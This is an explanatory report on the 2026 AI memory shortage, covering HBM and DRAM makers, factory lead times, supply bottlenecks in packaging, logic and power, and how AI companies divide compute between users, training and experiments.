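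Samsung also makes phones and produces processors for other companies, but in the third quarter its chip division earned about 99 per cent of the company's operating profit. SK Hynix, the other Korean maker, specialises in memory and supplies HBM to Nvidia. Micron, an American company, announced in December 2025 that it would wind down Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to have more memory for AI customers.

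Samsung may have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM in the third quarter, according to an estimate by Bernstein. Bernstein based the estimate on export statistics from the Korean provinces where the companies have their plants, so it could easily be off by more than the gap between them. Samsung says it has already reached its goal of an HBM share as large as its DRAM share (권, 2026, *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*). Whether or not Samsung leads, a supplier's share can change by 12 percentage points in a single quarter, which suggests that the three firms compete for AI customers.

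A fourth supplier would have a much harder time. It would need experience in stacking, a chip designer willing to qualify its product, and a competitive DRAM process, which the incumbents have spent decades refining. It would also need a great deal of money. *Samsung sees AI memory demand outstripping supply, raising cost concerns* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Samsung expected to invest about $57.5 billion in its chip division in 2026 alone, although some of this goes to processors.

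The largest DRAM maker outside the big three is China's ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), with 9 per cent of DRAM revenue. Counterpoint expects this share to fall as Korean HBM4 reaches the market, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). American export controls also restrict what equipment CXMT can buy. Taiwan's Nanya raised its revenue by 60 per cent in one quarter but still has only about 2 per cent of the market. Nanya and its smaller Taiwanese rivals use older processes and sell the kinds of memory that the big three no longer make enough of.

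Small makers have also lost a source of cheap machines. When a large manufacturer upgrades a production line, it normally sells the old equipment to a budget producer. Burch reports that Korean companies have instead been storing working machines because they fear American retaliation if the equipment ends up with firms close to China.

### How long a new factory takes

A memory factory needs a cleanroom, a hall with heavily filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a die. Once the cleanroom is ready, the company installs hundreds of machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, and buyers have to order them long in advance. Engineers then run test wafers and correct faults until yields are high enough for volume production. Each round of testing is slow because a wafer spends months in the factory.

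SK Hynix's M15X plant in Cheongju, South Korea, shows how long this takes even when a company is in a hurry. SK Hynix announced the project in April 2024. In October 2025, Im reported in the Korean newspaper Financial News that the company had opened the cleanroom early and begun installing equipment. In its third-quarter results, SK Hynix (2026) said it expects the plant to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, 14 months after the first machines arrived and 32 months after the announcement.

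The first phase of SK Hynix's next site, at Yongin, is due to enter full operation in 2027. Most of the industry's other new factories will open later. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*, from late November 2026, predicts that the shortage will not ease before 2028 and cites a Counterpoint forecast that DRAM capacity will grow by 50 per cent between 2026 and 2028, or about 22 per cent a year.

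SK Hynix expects the market for AI data centres to grow by 40 per cent a year until 2030. The comparison is rough, because the second figure probably measures spending and the first production. But if AI's use of memory grows nearly as fast as the market, AI companies will have to keep buying memory that would otherwise go into phones and computers, which they can do because they can pay more.

More factory space may also yield fewer extra bits than it once did. Makers used to increase output by printing smaller memory cells, so that each wafer held more data, but SK Hynix says this is getting harder. Samsung points out that HBM4E and HBM5 will have larger dies than earlier generations and need more steps to make the metal wiring, as 권 reports. Both companies would like investors to believe that supply cannot catch up, but larger dies do mean fewer dies per wafer.

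### What the makers reported in late 2026

In the third quarter, SK Hynix had revenue of 104.6 trillion won (about 78 billion dollars), 80 per cent of which was operating profit. It expects demand to exceed supply through 2030. It has signed long-term agreements, usually for five years, with 14 major customers, and these cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028.

On a call with analysts, SK Hynix said its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029. Not all of that supply is under contract. The company also counted volumes still under discussion, which it considers very likely to become orders. It also said customers were asking for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply.

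Samsung reported a day later that it had sold all of its HBM for 2027 and that customers wanted more. It had signed long-term contracts with 10 large customers and was negotiating with another 10. It expects the gap between supply and demand to be wider in 2027 than in 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026). Samsung also predicts a tight market in 2028, but it cited market research firms for this, so its forecast isn't independent of theirs.

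Micron has presold at least $150 billion of memory under multi-year contracts, Hindustan Times reports. Customers who once relied on informal agreements now often pay 25 to 30 per cent in advance, according to a Citi analyst, and some help pay for new factories. Some AI companies station employees near Samsung's plants to check on their deliveries every day.

Forecasts reported in November and December differ on when the shortage will ease. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese company that turns memory chips into finished modules, expects the worst of it to last until mid-2027 and sees little chance of a balanced market before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). TrendForce expects prices to level off in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. In TrendForce's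 more pessimistic scenario for the makers, prices start falling in the last quarter of 2027.

Prices were still rising at the end of 2026, but more slowly. Industry revenue in the third quarter rose 24.5 per cent from the second, to over 192 billion dollars, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). TrendForce expected contract prices of ordinary DRAM to rise another 10 to 15 per cent in the fourth quarter. Almost half of all purchases now fall under long-term agreements with a price ceiling, and makers of phones and computers can hardly pay higher prices.

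### Whether the makers are prolonging the shortage

Memory makers profit from scarcity, and they also profit when others expect it to last. Samsung's shares fell by as much as 6.2 per cent on the morning it published its results. A Morningstar analyst thought the likely reason was that Samsung expected a slightly shorter shortage than SK Hynix did, though disappointment over shareholder returns may also have contributed. Samsung had predicted two more years of shortage, and a company whose shares fall after such a forecast has little reason to look for signs of an earlier end. Jason Chen, the head of the computer maker Acer, accused memory makers of hyping the shortage to protect their margins, though Acer buys memory and so has its own interest in lower prices.

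In 2005, Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing DRAM prices between 1999 and 2002. That doesn't show that they are fixing prices now, but it is a reason not to dismiss the suspicion that they are.

SK Hynix's plans partly support a milder version of the charge. The company is building the shells of new factories early, but it will open the cleanrooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires. It is not short of money. According to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026), it plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026 and to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders, much of it from one-off gains on its stake in the Japanese chipmaker Kioxia.

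However, SK Hynix could not have used that money to make much more memory in 2026, because the space it had to fill that year depended on what it had started to build by about 2024. The 40 trillion won is also a third more than it spent in 2025, and Samsung increased its investment in chips by 62 per cent. With margins of 80 per cent, any of the three could profit greatly by expanding while its rivals held back. The present shortage therefore looks mostly real. The makers can partly control how long it lasts after 2027 by choosing how fast to fill their new buildings.

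### Whether buyers have ordered too much

Burch blames the buyers, and OpenAI in particular. In October 2025, reports appeared that OpenAI planned to take up to 900,000 DRAM wafers a month from Samsung and SK Hynix for Stargate, its data centre project, or about 40 per cent of the world's output. That would be 10.8 million wafers a year. Burch estimates that a Stargate cluster drawing 10 gigawatts of power needs about three million boards with Nvidia chips, and that each uses about half a wafer of memory. She puts the total at about three million wafers, less than 30 per cent of the order. (Half a wafer for each of three million boards is actually 1.5 million, which would make the excess even larger.)

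She offers two explanations. OpenAI may have been securing supplies for later growth, or it may have been trying to keep memory out of phones and laptops so that people would have to pay for its AI models instead of running capable ones on their own devices.

The 900,000 figure is the weak point in this argument. A South Korean presidential adviser said that OpenAI was "seeking to order 900,000 semiconductor wafers in 2029", but he didn't say this was a monthly figure. If it was the total for the year, OpenAI would be getting less than a third of the wafers Burch thinks it needs. If it was monthly, it would have been over two thirds of what Samsung and SK Hynix could make together in February 2026, so OpenAI cannot have been receiving anything close to that many then. The plan could still have frightened other buyers into ordering early. Burch reports that DRAM stocks fell from 9.5 weeks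 of supply in July 2025 to about three weeks in early December.

Under the second explanation, OpenAI would also be paying for millions of wafers it did not need and driving up the price of those it did. Burch presents the idea as a hypothetical, and nothing in her figures distinguishes it from ordinary stockpiling.

Over-ordering on a smaller scale is much more plausible. A buyer who needs 100 units and expects to receive half of what it asks for has a good reason to ask for 200. Another may ask all three makers for the full amount and plan to accept whichever offer comes first. SK Hynix says requests exceed twice its supply, but those requests may include a lot of over-ordering. Orders with a deposit are better evidence of real demand, because a customer who has paid a quarter of the price in advance probably wants the memory. SK Hynix says that before deciding how much to build, it also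 checks whether its customers can raise the money and get the other parts they need.

### How a shortage turns into a glut

The memory industry has a long history of booms that ended in oversupply. High prices lead every maker to expand at once, and the new factories open together two or three years later. Suppose demand is 110 and supply is 100, and each of three makers builds enough to close the gap by itself. Supply then rises to 130. Unless demand has grown to match, prices collapse, and they stay low because a company that has paid for a factory will keep running it as long as the price covers the running costs. After the pandemic boom, SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023.

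Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted, supply-limited business*, argues that long-term agreements are replacing this cycle, at least for now. The agreements should dampen it, because a maker that knows what it will sell in 2028 has less need to guess at demand. But they leave almost half of SK Hynix's capacity for 2027 and 2028 uncovered, and contract prices still follow the market within an agreed range. Nobody has yet seen whether customers will honor these contracts in a glut, when leaving one could save a customer billions.

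*Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026), an analysis for the American think tank CSIS, lists future overcapacity among the risks of the current expansion. Investors seem to share the worry. In late October, SK Hynix's shares were just over 50 per cent below their mid-year peak, even after rising almost 11 per cent in one day. The Bank of Korea estimated that South Korean exports could fall up to 100 billion dollars short of earlier forecasts if large American technology companies cut infrastructure spending.

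TrendForce and the makers agree that a lot of new capacity will arrive around 2028, but they disagree, mostly about demand. SK Hynix expects the big cloud companies to raise their capital spending by more than 60 per cent in 2027. TrendForce expects high prices to keep reducing sales of phones and computers. It has already seen Chinese cloud companies cut their demand for server memory, and it doubts that American cloud companies can keep making up the difference.

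Why memory prices fall would matter as much to AI research as when they fall. If they fall because new factories have opened, laboratories will be able to get more chips for their experiments. But if they fall because AI companies have run out of money or places to build data centres, laboratories will be buying fewer chips even though memory is cheap.

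## Whether memory or another part limits the number of AI chips

More HBM leads to more AI chips only if there is also enough packaging capacity and logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC supplies most of both. Its packaging process, CoWoS, places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon that holds the wiring between them.

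If all chips have the same design, the number that manufacturers can finish in a year is:

chips = the smallest of (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip), (packaging capacity) and (sets of logic dies)

Suppose there are 10 million HBM stacks and each chip uses 8, so there is enough memory for 1.25 million chips. If the packaging lines can handle 1.5 million chips and there are logic dies for 2 million, memory is the limit. Losing 10 per cent of the stacks would then reduce the number of chips by 10 per cent.

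If the designer changes the chip to use 6 stacks, the same memory is enough for almost 1.67 million chips, but packaging limits output to 1.5 million. Losing 10 per cent of the stacks would no longer reduce output, because the remaining 9 million are exactly enough for 1.5 million chips. The redesign has therefore cut the pass-through from memory to chips from one to zero, with no change in memory supply.

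How much a memory shortage reduces chip output also depends on the next scarcest part. With 8 stacks per chip and unlimited HBM, the plants could still package only 1.5 million chips, so the shortage reduces output by 250,000 chips. SK Hynix's customers asked for more than twice as much HBM as it could supply, but they might not have been able to make twice as many chips with it.

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* notes that sales figures alone aren't enough to identify which part is scarce, because chip designs need different amounts of each part. One Blackwell Ultra uses about as much HBM as two H200s, so memory can run short when buyers switch to the newer chip, even if the number of chips stays the same.

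### Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025

Manufacturers do not publish how many of their parts go into AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates the number used by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four largest American designers. It first estimates how many chips each company sold, largely from revenue and assumed prices. It then multiplies this by the number of parts each chip needs, allows for faulty parts and unfinished stock, and compares the result with an estimate of world supply. It repeats the calculation 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain numbers to see how far errors could change the answer.

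Epoch AI uses different kinds of evidence to estimate the supply of each component. For logic, it divides TSMC's revenue by estimated wafer prices. For packaging, it uses analysts' estimates of monthly capacity, which rose from about 13,000–16,000 wafers at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. It measures HBM in dollars, using Micron's estimates of the total market, which were $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. It also adjusts for production time, since factories make the logic dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships and package the chip about 8 weeks before.

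| Part | Four designers' share of world supply, 2025 | Share of component cost, early 2024 | Share of component cost, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | over 90% (by value) | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging | over 90%, or 80–85% | 19% | 15% |
| Advanced logic | 11–12% | 14% | 13% |

The two packaging figures come from different Epoch AI pages. The higher one covers all of 2025, while the lower one, from *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), applies after TSMC had expanded. This difference in timing probably explains part of the gap, since the four designers were taking nearly all of the capacity at the start of the year.

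According to Epoch AI, packaging was the main limit on the number of AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM then took its place. Chinese companies had been buying a lot of HBM, including about $1.4 billion worth from Samsung in December 2024 alone, just before American export controls closed off most of that market. Although the controls should have left more for other buyers, American designers were moving to chips with more memory, and by the second half of 2025 they were using nearly all the HBM supply. Nvidia alone took more than three quarters of it at the end of the year. For 2026, Dan Kim of the research firm TechInsights expected 97 per cent of demand for HBM to come from the United States.

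A share of over 90 per cent is weaker evidence of a shortage than it looks, because hardly anything except AI chips uses HBM and the four designers would take most of it even in a glut. Epoch AI also bases its supply figure on market size, which reflects what customers bought rather than what they wanted to buy. Better evidence is that all three makers were effectively sold out and that customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including the lithography machines.

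Phones, computers and networking equipment used most of the advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, so an AI company that wanted more could outbid other customers without waiting for a new factory. Epoch AI therefore calls logic a "softer constraint" for those years.

Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, published by Epoch AI on 21 May, estimates that the four designers' spending on HBM rose from about $12 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2025. Their spending on all components rose from $22 billion to $52 billion, so HBM accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

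Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 60 to 67 per cent of the cost in late 2025, if only the price of HBM is uncertain. If the cost estimates for all the parts were wrong in the least favourable directions, the range would be 54 to 73 per cent, which overlaps with the equivalent range of 42 to 62 per cent for early 2024. Memory's share therefore probably rose, but this is not certain. Epoch AI attributes the rise to the larger amount of memory on each chip, so it is not entirely a sign of scarcity. The data stop at the end of 2025, before most of the price increases described in the previous section.

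### Fewer chips and dearer chips

Scarce memory can leave a company unable to buy some of the chips it wants, no matter how much it offers to pay. It can also make chips more expensive, so that a given budget buys fewer. The shortage of chips occurs only when memory is the part that limits how many can be made, but prices can rise even when another part is the limit, because buyers pay for the memory in every chip.

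The large cloud companies have put figures on the second effect. In April 2026 Microsoft told investors that higher component prices accounted for about $25 billion of the roughly $190 billion it planned to invest that year. The same equipment would have cost $165 billion at the old prices, so Microsoft was paying about 15 per cent more. Components include more than memory, and memory includes the ordinary DRAM in servers, so HBM can account for only part of the increase. (Microsoft later lowered the total to $175 billion because it changed how it accounts for data centre leases. Its plans were the same, The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026) reports.)

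Meta raised its own forecast by $10 billion the same day, to between $125 billion and $145 billion. The increase is about 7 per cent of the new range's midpoint. Its finance chief, Susan Li, attributed the increase mainly to higher component prices and to a lesser extent to additional data centre costs, according to CEOInterviews' *Susan Li on capital expenditures*. Fortune (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, specifically mentioned "memory pricing". By October the range was $135 billion to $145 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Stocktwits AI Roundup*.

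Both companies responded by spending more, so in their case higher prices did not obviously reduce the number of chips. Microsoft was still short of capacity. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, was confident that it could get the equipment in its plan but expected demand to exceed capacity through at least 2026.

A laboratory with a fixed budget has to buy fewer chips when higher memory prices make each chip more expensive. Suppose a chip sells for $40,000 and contains $10,000 worth of parts, including $6,300 of HBM. If the price of HBM doubles and the seller passes on only the extra cost, the chip costs $46,300, and a budget of $1 billion buys about 21,600 chips instead of 25,000. This 14 per cent fall is much less than the rise in memory prices because most of the original price was the seller's margin and other costs.

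A company that designs its own chips, as Google does, pays less margin to other companies, so its cost per chip would rise by a larger percentage. If it paid only for the parts, its cost would rise from $10,000 to $16,300 per chip, which is still much less than the laboratory would pay.

Newer chips can make up for a moderate price increase fairly quickly. Epoch AI estimated in August 2026 that the performance per dollar of AI chips had grown by an average of 49 per cent a year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, a 15 per cent price increase cancels about four months of improvement. However, the average could hide a slowdown in 2026.

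The price of memory will matter more if the big buyers can no longer increase their budgets. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon spent $207 billion on AI infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $113 billion a year earlier, and all except Microsoft had negative cash flow, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already borrowed money and planned to raise $85 billion by issuing shares. A fund manager quoted in The Business Times' *AI spending fears threaten to swamp Big Tech's strong earnings* (2026) said investors had "absolutely no patience right now for higher capex". If investors stay impatient, money could limit how many chips these companies buy. Expensive memory would then still hold back research, even if there were enough of it for every chip they could afford.

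### Why logic may become the limit

A shortage of one part usually leads to a shortage of another. The scarce part earns its maker a lot of money, so the maker expands production. Manufacturers can then finish more chips, so they need more of every other part. In the invented example, raising HBM output from 10 million to 12 million stacks brings the total to 1.5 million chips, and more HBM doesn't help until the packaging plants expand. If they do, more HBM can raise the total to 2 million chips before logic dies run short.

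Something similar happened when TSMC expanded packaging almost fivefold in two years, because each additional package needed HBM. Logic could be the next limit because the newest AI chips have moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which fits more transistors into the same area than earlier processes. Google's seventh-generation TPU, AMD's MI350 and Nvidia's Rubin all use it.

In November 2025, before Hassabis spoke about memory, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said the company's advanced capacity was "around 3-times short", according to Tom's Hardware. He didn't specify which processes he meant, and TSMC benefits from the impression that its capacity is scarce. But other reports also indicate that capacity was tight. TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026), from early February, describes 3-nanometre capacity as fully booked through 2026 and 2027, with some large customers considering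 Samsung or Intel instead.

By March the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES was calling TSMC's manufacturing capacity the industry's biggest bottleneck, according to TechNode's *TSMC faces broad 3nm capacity shortage, fueling supply chain battle* (2026). TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) reports that output rose to between 160,000 and 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter but still fell short of demand.

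*The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, published in March 2026 by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that packaging and data centre power were the main constraints in earlier years, but that by then there was too little factory capacity for both advanced logic and memory.

AI companies can still take logic wafers from phone makers. According to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*, SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers meant for phones would be enough for about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUs. The memory shortage makes phones more expensive, so people buy fewer of them and TSMC can give the spare wafers to AI companies. But the extra chips would also need HBM. At 8 stacks each, the 700,000 Rubin chips would need 5.6 million stacks.

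AI companies are running out of wafers to buy away from other customers. SemiAnalysis expects AI's share of 3-nanometre output to grow from just under 60 per cent in 2026 to 86 per cent in 2027. (Epoch AI's figure of 11 to 12 per cent is much lower partly because it covers earlier years and partly because it includes the 5-nanometre generation.) At 86 per cent, outbidding every other customer would add at most about a sixth to AI companies' supply. Much as with HBM, only new factories could then increase the supply of logic wafers by much.

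Memory and logic also depend on some of the same machines. According to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki (2026), Dylan Patel, founder of SemiAnalysis, thinks ASML's most advanced lithography machines could be the next bottleneck. TSMC needs them for logic, and the memory makers use them for their newest DRAM. If ASML can't build enough for both, selling more machines to SK Hynix would leave fewer for TSMC, so relieving the memory shortage could make the logic shortage worse.

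Judging by prices, memory seems to have been scarcer than logic in 2026. TSMC was planning to raise 3-nanometre prices by up to 15 per cent in the second half of the year, while the price of some memory chips had risen tenfold in a year, Hindustan Times reports. The comparison is imperfect because TSMC may charge its long-standing customers less than they would be willing to pay, and because HBM prices rose less than those of ordinary memory. Still, Epoch AI expects the memory bottleneck to continue through 2027. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects supply in 2027 and 2028 to be "much tighter" than in 2026, according to Hively.

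HBM was most likely the limit for most designers in 2026, with 3-nanometre logic close behind. If so, extra HBM would have led to more chips, though perhaps not many more before logic ran short.

### The case for electric power

Electric power limits how many chips a company can run, however many are made. DIGITIMES's *Power, not chips, is now the binding constraint for AI data centers*, from June 2026, argues that the electricity grid cannot expand as fast as computing capacity. Projects totaling more than 2,500 gigawatts are waiting for grid connections. A company can generate its own power with gas turbines, but some buyers wait up to five years for them.

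The 2,500 gigawatts include solar farms, wind farms and storage, so much of the queue would supply electricity, not use it. Fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it, are a quicker alternative to turbines. They can be ready within months, and the market leader, Bloom Energy, is aiming for two to five gigawatts of capacity.

Memory prices were still rising at the end of 2026, which suggests that most buyers had somewhere to plug in new chips. Otherwise, they would probably have bid less for the chips, and memory prices would have stopped rising. Some companies may have been buying ahead for data centres that were not yet ready, but few would want to store many expensive chips for long, since newer ones soon outperform them.

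Power can still limit one company while another has empty data centres and no chips. A shortage of power can also increase demand for HBM, because a company with a fixed supply of electricity wants the chips that do the most work per watt. Those are usually the newest chips, which tend to carry the most memory. DIGITIMES reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system produces ten times as many tokens per megawatt as an earlier Blackwell system. If that is even roughly right, a company short of power has a good reason to replace chips that still work.

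### Hardware that needs less HBM

Chip designers can respond to the shortage by putting less memory on each chip. Nvidia announced Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, with 16 stacks and 1 TB of HBM4E. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* cites a report from August 2026 that the company was testing versions with 256 or 192 GB. Some had fewer stacks, and some used the older HBM4. Nvidia may never sell these versions, but the tests suggest it was worried about getting enough HBM.

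Chips with less memory would help some experiments but do little for others, because they spread the same memory over more processors. In the invented example, cutting each chip from 8 stacks to 6 raises the number of chips by 20 per cent, to 1.5 million, but these chips use only 9 million of the 10 million available stacks. Total computing power rises by 20 per cent, while total memory bandwidth falls by 10 per cent. (The designer could use all the memory by making a million chips with 6 stacks and half a million with 8.) Pre-training experiments would benefit, since arithmetic limits their speed. Reinforcement learning would benefit little, because generating rollouts depends mainly on bandwidth and on memory capacity for the caches.

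The same holds for Rubin Ultra. The 18.4-billion-parameter model described earlier needs 33.5 GB of cache for each request with 128,000 tokens of context. A chip with 1 TB has room for the weights and 29 such requests, while one with 256 GB has room for the weights and 7. Four of the smaller chips can handle 28 requests, about as many as one large chip, but they need four times as many logic dies.

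Some tasks, such as reading a prompt, can use cheaper memory. Reading a prompt needs little bandwidth because the model can process thousands of tokens at once, as in pre-training. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a chip for this task, Rubin CPX, with 128 GB of the memory normally found in graphics cards. The same three companies make this memory, but they don't have to stack it. A chip like this mostly helps companies whose users submit long documents or large amounts of code. It could also help experiments with agents, which read a lot, but it would do little for experiments in which the model writes long answers to short questions.

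Other designs avoid HBM by storing the model in SRAM, a type of memory built into the logic die. SRAM is extremely fast but takes up far more silicon per bit than DRAM. The American company Cerebras makes a wafer-sized chip that holds 44 GB of SRAM. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each would fill 23 of these chips, not counting caches. Training needs about 16 times as much memory, so most of the data would have to be stored outside the SRAM.

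SRAM chips are therefore mainly useful for serving users who want fast answers. They could also speed up reinforcement learning by shortening the wait for the longest rollouts, provided the laboratory can load the updated weights quickly after each training step. But they use logic wafers in place of HBM, which would be a disadvantage if advanced logic became scarcer than HBM. Cerebras's current chip avoids the worst of the competition for advanced logic because it uses the 5-nanometre process.

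Companies can also share memory between servers. Each server usually has enough DRAM for its own busiest moments, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. Suppose ten servers have 2 TB each but typically use only 1 TB each. If they are rarely busy at the same moment, a shared pool of 13 TB might be enough instead of 20 TB. Compute Express Link (CXL), a seven-year-old standard for connecting processors and memory, makes such pools possible. Companies were slow to adopt it, partly because fetching data this way takes longer, according to The Information. But two Google employees said the company had begun to use it in its data centres.

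Like offloading, CXL is too slow for weights but suits data that the chip seldom needs, such as the caches of users who have paused a conversation, or the master copies and running averages used in training. It can therefore help experiments as well as serving, though mainly by making the servers around the AI chips cheaper. Any effect on HBM is indirect. If data centres need less ordinary DRAM, memory makers can switch some wafers to HBM.

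## How AI companies divide their chips between users, training and experiments

An AI company usually draws on one stock of chips to serve its users, train the models it releases and run experiments. If it gets fewer chips than it planned for, the harm to research depends on which of these uses it cuts. Almost no company publishes how it divides its chips, so most of the evidence comes from leaked accounts and the documents companies file before going public.

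### What final training runs cost

OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024. Epoch AI relied on press reports that $1.8 billion of this went to serving users and $3 billion to training. OpenAI's accounts also included $1 billion for research, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the cost was spread over two years, so it estimated that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research in 2024 and $5 billion on training and research together (R&D).

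Epoch AI estimated how much of that went to final training runs from the cost of training the models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and spring 2025. GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Those ranges put the cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion, and values near the middle give about $400 million. With the other models included, the best estimate for final training runs is about $480 million, or 9.6 per cent of R&D spending.

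The share could easily be off by a few percentage points. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years, R&D comes to $6 billion and the share falls to 8 per cent. The accounts also date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were forecasts. But even if GPT-4.5 cost $1.2 billion, that was less than a quarter of the R&D budget.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found much the same at two far smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending on R&D compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

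| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The two companies did not disclose what their final training runs cost, so Denain and Wu calculated it from the number of operations each run needed:

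cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip reaches in practice, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. For example, a run of 10²⁴ operations on chips as fast as the H100, at a quarter of peak speed, takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which costs $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Because companies pay for training some months before a release, Denain and Wu compared each year's spending with the models released in the twelve months that began one quarter later.

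The estimates have wide error bars. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 per cent utilisation for pre-training and a lower range for reinforcement learning, which their article gives as 5 to 20 per cent in one place and 1 to 10 per cent in another. A run at 2 per cent utilisation needs five times as much chip time as the same run at 10 per cent.

MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share is 12.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 6.4 to 23.5 per cent. That estimate is somewhat too low because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Z.ai's R&D figure covers only fees to outside computing services and omits the hardware the company owns, so its true share may be below 12.3 per cent.

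Experiments used only part of the remaining R&D budget. Companies also use R&D compute to generate training data with existing models and to train models they never release.

Spending also overstates experiments' share of the computation. Engineers keep the chips as busy as they can during a final training run, while experiments lose time to failed jobs, debugging and waits between runs. Suppose a company spends $10 million on a final run at 30 per cent utilisation and $90 million on other R&D at 15 per cent. The final run then accounts for 10 per cent of the spending but 18 per cent of the computation. Spending is still the better guide to the effects of a chip shortage, because a chip that sits idle in one experiment is unavailable for another.

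Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, since it can copy what has worked. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, says MiniMax collected over 13 million exchanges with Claude for use in training. Z.ai's share doesn't fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question. If the idea is right, a shortage of compute for experiments slows the leading laboratories more than their followers, at least until the followers run out of discoveries to copy.

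### Newer figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's cloud bill rose to $16.3 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute that year about equally between R&D and serving users. If it split the money the same way, spending on R&D grew by about 60 per cent while spending on serving users grew about four and a half times.

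Anthropic published the prospectus for its planned share listing in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, a Tom's Hardware article, uses the company's accounts to estimate how its compute is split between R&D and other uses.

| Company and period | Compute bill | Serving users | R&D |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 26% | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | about half | about half |
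| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | up to 44% | at least 52% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | up to 27% | at least 66% |

Most of what is missing from Anthropic's rows is free access to Claude. The company's R&D figure also includes its own use of Claude, which was considerable by 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that more than 30,000 AI agents for research and engineering were running at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Some were presumably running experiments, but an agent that writes ordinary software also uses R&D compute without testing any idea about AI.

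Anthropic has not published how it divides R&D compute between final training runs and experiments. In September 2026 it argued in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public should know how laboratories allocate compute. It also released the share of its R&D compute that went to safety research, which Infobae gives as 6 per cent for a week in July. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so the 6 per cent is weak evidence of whether safety teams get the chips they ask for.

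Press reports based on leaked figures had put Anthropic's compute spending for 2025 at $6.8 billion, including $4.1 billion for R&D, according to Epoch AI. The Wall Street Journal found a figure of $7.3 billion in the draft prospectus, thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The leaked total was therefore about 7 per cent too low, which makes the similar reports about OpenAI easier to trust.

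### If users come first

Serving users can take a growing share of a company's compute because their demand grows fast. In May 2026, Emberson and Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to generate them, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 30 to serve users and 70 for R&D. A year later, demand from users has grown fourfold, to 120 units, and the company meets all of it first. If its fleet of chips has tripled to 300 units as planned, 180 are left for R&D. If a shortage has held the fleet to 200 units, a third less than planned, R&D gets only 80, which is 56 per cent less.

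When a company protects its users completely, the effect is:

percentage cut in R&D = percentage cut in fleet ÷ R&D's share of the planned fleet

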